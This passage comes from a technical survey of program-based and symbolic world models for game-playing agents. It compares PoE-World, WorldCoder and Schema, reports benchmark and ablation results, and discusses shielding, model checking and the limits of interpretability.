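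probability ∝ p₁^θ₁ · p₂^θ₂ · …

Suppose the player presses left beside a wall. One program gives a probability of 0.9 to moving and 0.1 to standing still, while a second program, which covers walls, gives 0.1 and 0.9. If their weights, used as exponents, are 1 and 2, moving gets 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009 and standing still gets 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081. Scaled to add up to 1, these become probabilities of 0.1 for moving and 0.9 for standing still. A person can read either program alone, but needs both programs and their weights to work out the prediction.

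The agent learned *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge* from demonstrations of fewer than 1,000 frames and at most 3,000 further steps. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also tested it on altered versions of both games that rearranged familiar objects, with three balls in *Pong* and extra skulls and ladders in *Montezuma's Revenge*. They compared the agent with WorldCoder and with PPO, which doesn't learn a dynamics model.

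| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World was the only method to collect the first key in *Montezuma's Revenge*, which gives a score of 100. In a separate count, though, its planner succeeded in only five of nine attempts. PoE-World lost badly at *Pong*, where PPO did much better once it had enough experience.

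WorldCoder's program for *Montezuma's Revenge* had fewer than 100 lines, so a person could read it in a few minutes, but it wrongly let the player fly around the map. WorldCoder's programs also sometimes included bullets that don't exist in the game. PoE-World's model had more than 4,000 lines and represented platforms and ladders much better, but it predicted the whole next scene correctly in only 31 percent of randomly chosen frames, compared with 10 percent for WorldCoder. A readable model can therefore fail as a simulator, as the latent models of CartPole did.

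### Learning games without instructions

More recent systems let the language model control the whole process, including which experiments to run. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report some of the best results with Schema, which they tested on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark gives an agent coloured grids and a few possible actions but doesn't explain the rules or the goal.

Schema stores its current theory of the game as a program. Before relying on a new version, it can replay every recorded action through the program and list the wrong predictions. It then uses the program to search for a plan and carries it out one action at a time, checking each prediction. In one game, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but the key turned blue. Schema stopped the plan and returned the mismatch to the language model, which had not yet accounted for an object that changes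 the key's colour.

The benchmark's main score combines the levels an agent completes with how few actions it needs, and 100 percent matches people playing for the first time. With the language model Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99.2 percent. The same model scored 58.7 percent in Claude Code, a general coding tool where it could also write notes and run programs, so the ability to write code was not enough to match Schema's score. However, the games were public, and the developers could study them while building the system.

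To find out which parts of Schema mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and tested each version on ten of the hardest games. They used a different language model, Claude Opus 4.8, for these tests.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.9% |
| Theory written in prose instead of code | 58.8% |
| No replay of past actions | 62.3% |
| No planner | 59.2% |
| No check after each action | 52.4% |

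The version that kept its theory in prose did worse, even though people can read prose at least as easily as code. This suggests that the agent benefited from being able to run its theory rather than from the theory being readable. The experiments measured how well the agent played and didn't test whether people understood its programs.

A program that fits every record can still be wrong about what happens next. In one level of the game LS20, the program in the version without checks treated refuelling stations as reusable. The agent continued for 42 actions after the first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy.

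### Checking, correcting and editing a written model

Suppose cell (3,6) of the one-door grid contains lava. A short script can run the repaired function for every cell and action and list the moves that end there: south from (2,6), east from (3,5) and west from (3,7). If another program blocks these three moves, the agent can't enter the lava, whatever action its policy network outputs. *Utilization and Synthesis of Symbolic World Models* (Hunt, 2024) uses a symbolic model this way to keep a learning agent safe during and after training.

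With a latent model, someone would first have to find out which vectors stand for the lava, and there may be too many possible vectors to check. The guarantee for a written model holds in the real environment only if the program is right. If the floor is slippery and the program leaves this out, a permitted move could still end in the lava.

A wrong prediction from a written model also helps a person find the error in the model. In the grid example, the mistake at (1,3) comes from a missing condition about the wall. In a network, many weights contribute to every prediction, and a change that corrects one prediction may alter others. A change to code can also do this, but the problem is easier to catch. In another of Schema's games, the version without replay changed its program to identify the active piece. Predictions improved on the current level, but the share of all past transitions that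 the program reproduced fell from 97.7 to 65.2 percent. Replaying the recorded transitions would have revealed this drop immediately.

Editing is just as direct. If the door moved to the top row of the grid, changing one number in the repaired function from 2 to 1 would update every affected transition. A trained network would usually need new experience of the moved door. Tang and colleagues report that WorldCoder can transfer its knowledge to a new environment by editing its code.

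Written models also work with standard planners. MuZero can search its latent model too, but it needs trained networks to evaluate the states it reaches. Schema's language model can write any goal as a test, such as "the key is blue", and run a standard search until a simulated state passes. On one level of LS20, the version of Schema without a planner took 233 actions to finish, compared with 65 for the full system, even though its program had passed all 252 checks against its records.

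The rule lists for Seaquest left the steering to a network. With a written dynamics model, readers can see what the agent predicts each action will do, and if the planner is a standard one, they know it chose a plan because the plan reaches the goal in the model. But a language model still decides which goal to pursue and which experiment to run, and how it makes those choices may be as hard to inspect as the workings of any other network.

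### Symbols, chance and thousands of lines

These learned programs all need input that code can handle. WorldCoder receives a list of objects with names and coordinates. PoE-World plays Atari games using an object detector, which was so unreliable that Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to correct it by hand for each game. They chose only two games because repeating this work for the whole Atari collection wasn't feasible. Schema has to identify objects itself, but it starts from a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, which is much cleaner than a camera image.

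Chance and hidden information need special treatment. *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (2025) asks a language model to write every random event explicitly in the code and tells it, "Do not overfit to the specific samples." *OPINE-World* (2026) keeps a Python model alongside a description in ordinary language and a measure of uncertainty about the objects, so the agent can record ideas that it can't yet turn into code.

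Continuous motion is harder to write as a program than a step on a grid. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the programs of Piriyakulkij and colleagues predict only a rough downward path for the character, not exactly how it lands. Separate constraints rule out impossible scenes, such as a character inside a platform. The planner succeeded in five of nine attempts with these constraints and two of nine without them, although the accuracy of next-step predictions hardly changed.

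Finding the program takes work too. Dainese, Merler and colleagues point out in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* that the language model has to write exact code with complicated logic and then debug a long program. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) says that repeatedly writing, correcting and running such models takes substantial computation. The early expense can be recovered over time. On a set of text games with hidden rules, Schema spent more than a simpler system on the early levels but less on later ones, where it could reuse what it had learned. It averaged $3.40 per completed level, compared with $4.00 for the simpler system.

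The programs can also become too long to read in full. In MazeBench, a three-dimensional world with 256 rooms, Schema had written 2,012 lines after about 20,000 actions, and a version that kept notes in prose had written 6,133. Schema's code was organised well enough for it to reuse a rule about sliding on ice roughly 25,000 actions after learning it. It planned and completed a 38-step route through a new ice maze with no wrong predictions. A person could look up that rule without reading the rest of the code, but wouldn't know whether another rule changed its effect.

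### Learned perception with a small discrete model

One way to avoid hand-made input is to have a neural network turn images into a small number of discrete states, then apply symbolic tools to those states. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues proposed this in *Neuro-Symbolic Planning under Uncertainty in Unknown Models*, a May 2026 workshop paper that describes work in progress and reports only preliminary experiments.

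Hudák and colleagues start from the design of Dreamer's world model. DreamerV2's discrete latent variables have 32³² possible combinations, or about 10⁴⁸, and they reduce this to a few hundred. They can then run the learned model once for every state and action and record the results in a table of probabilities. To find a policy from this table, they use Storm, a model checker, which is a program that calculates exact properties of such tables.

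In the first test, the model learned to add or subtract 1 from images of handwritten digits. It had 256 possible states, although 10 would have been enough. When the researchers decoded all of them into images, only about 10 were clear, and the rest were blurry or mixed several digits. The unclear states did little harm in this test because the model rarely reached them. They would matter more in model checking, which covers even unlikely states.

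On CartPole, the policies that Storm found were competitive with PPO's, but training was unstable. The encoder sometimes collapsed, mapping nearly everything to a few states. Rollouts also drifted when the model ran only on its own discrete states. Decoding each prediction into an observation and encoding it again improved the rollouts, which suggests that the encoder and the predictor used different codes, much as MuZero's did.

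Even if Hudák and colleagues solve these problems, someone will still have to name the states. A checker could calculate the chance of reaching "state 137" without anyone knowing whether that state is dangerous.

In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent keeps the state and rules of a virtual world in a program, and a learned video model turns them into realistic images. People can inspect and change the rules, but this approach doesn't help an agent that must first extract the symbols from images.

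### The case for mechanistic world models

*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) argues that a model should learn readable structure during training, so that people don't have to look for it afterwards. It cites work by Vafa and colleagues, whose networks predicted the orbits of planets accurately but hadn't learned Newton's laws, so no probe could have recovered those laws from them. The paper's aim is scientific discovery, but the argument also applies to an agent whose model predicts well for the wrong reasons.

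Their proposed mechanistic world model has a library of reusable mechanisms. Each mechanism specifies the types of variable that it takes and produces, along with a function that connects them. One mechanism might add a velocity to a position to get the next position. The model could apply it to a ball and then to a paddle by connecting it to different variables, without learning it again. Training would minimise three things together:

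loss = complexity + lack of reuse + prediction error

The complexity term could help with the problem of coordinates. The equations for the cart's position and velocity have four terms on their right-hand sides, while the equivalent equations for their sum and difference have six. Training a model only to predict wouldn't favour either version, but a penalty on complexity would favour position and velocity. The penalty wouldn't determine the coordinates completely, because measuring both quantities in the opposite direction gives equally simple equations if the push changes sign too.

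Posner and colleagues see PoE-World as partial progress because it learns separate mechanisms and combines them. But they note that program-based methods need symbolic input and fairly simple dynamics, and have so far worked mainly in games and symbolic puzzles. They compare ten existing methods on six properties, including whether each can discover its own variables and scale up, and find that none has all six. They credit their own proposal with all six, but acknowledge that nobody has built a complete version of it. They also accept that larger predictive models might develop some of this structure without being designed for it.

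They call such a model interpretable by construction, which is more than the design guarantees. The learned types have no labels either, and the function inside a mechanism could be a neural network. Splitting a model into parts and showing how they connect would make it easier to investigate, but a person might still be unable to read an individual part. Posner and colleagues call for tests in environments where researchers know the true variables and mechanisms, so they can check what a model has recovered as well as how accurately it predicts.
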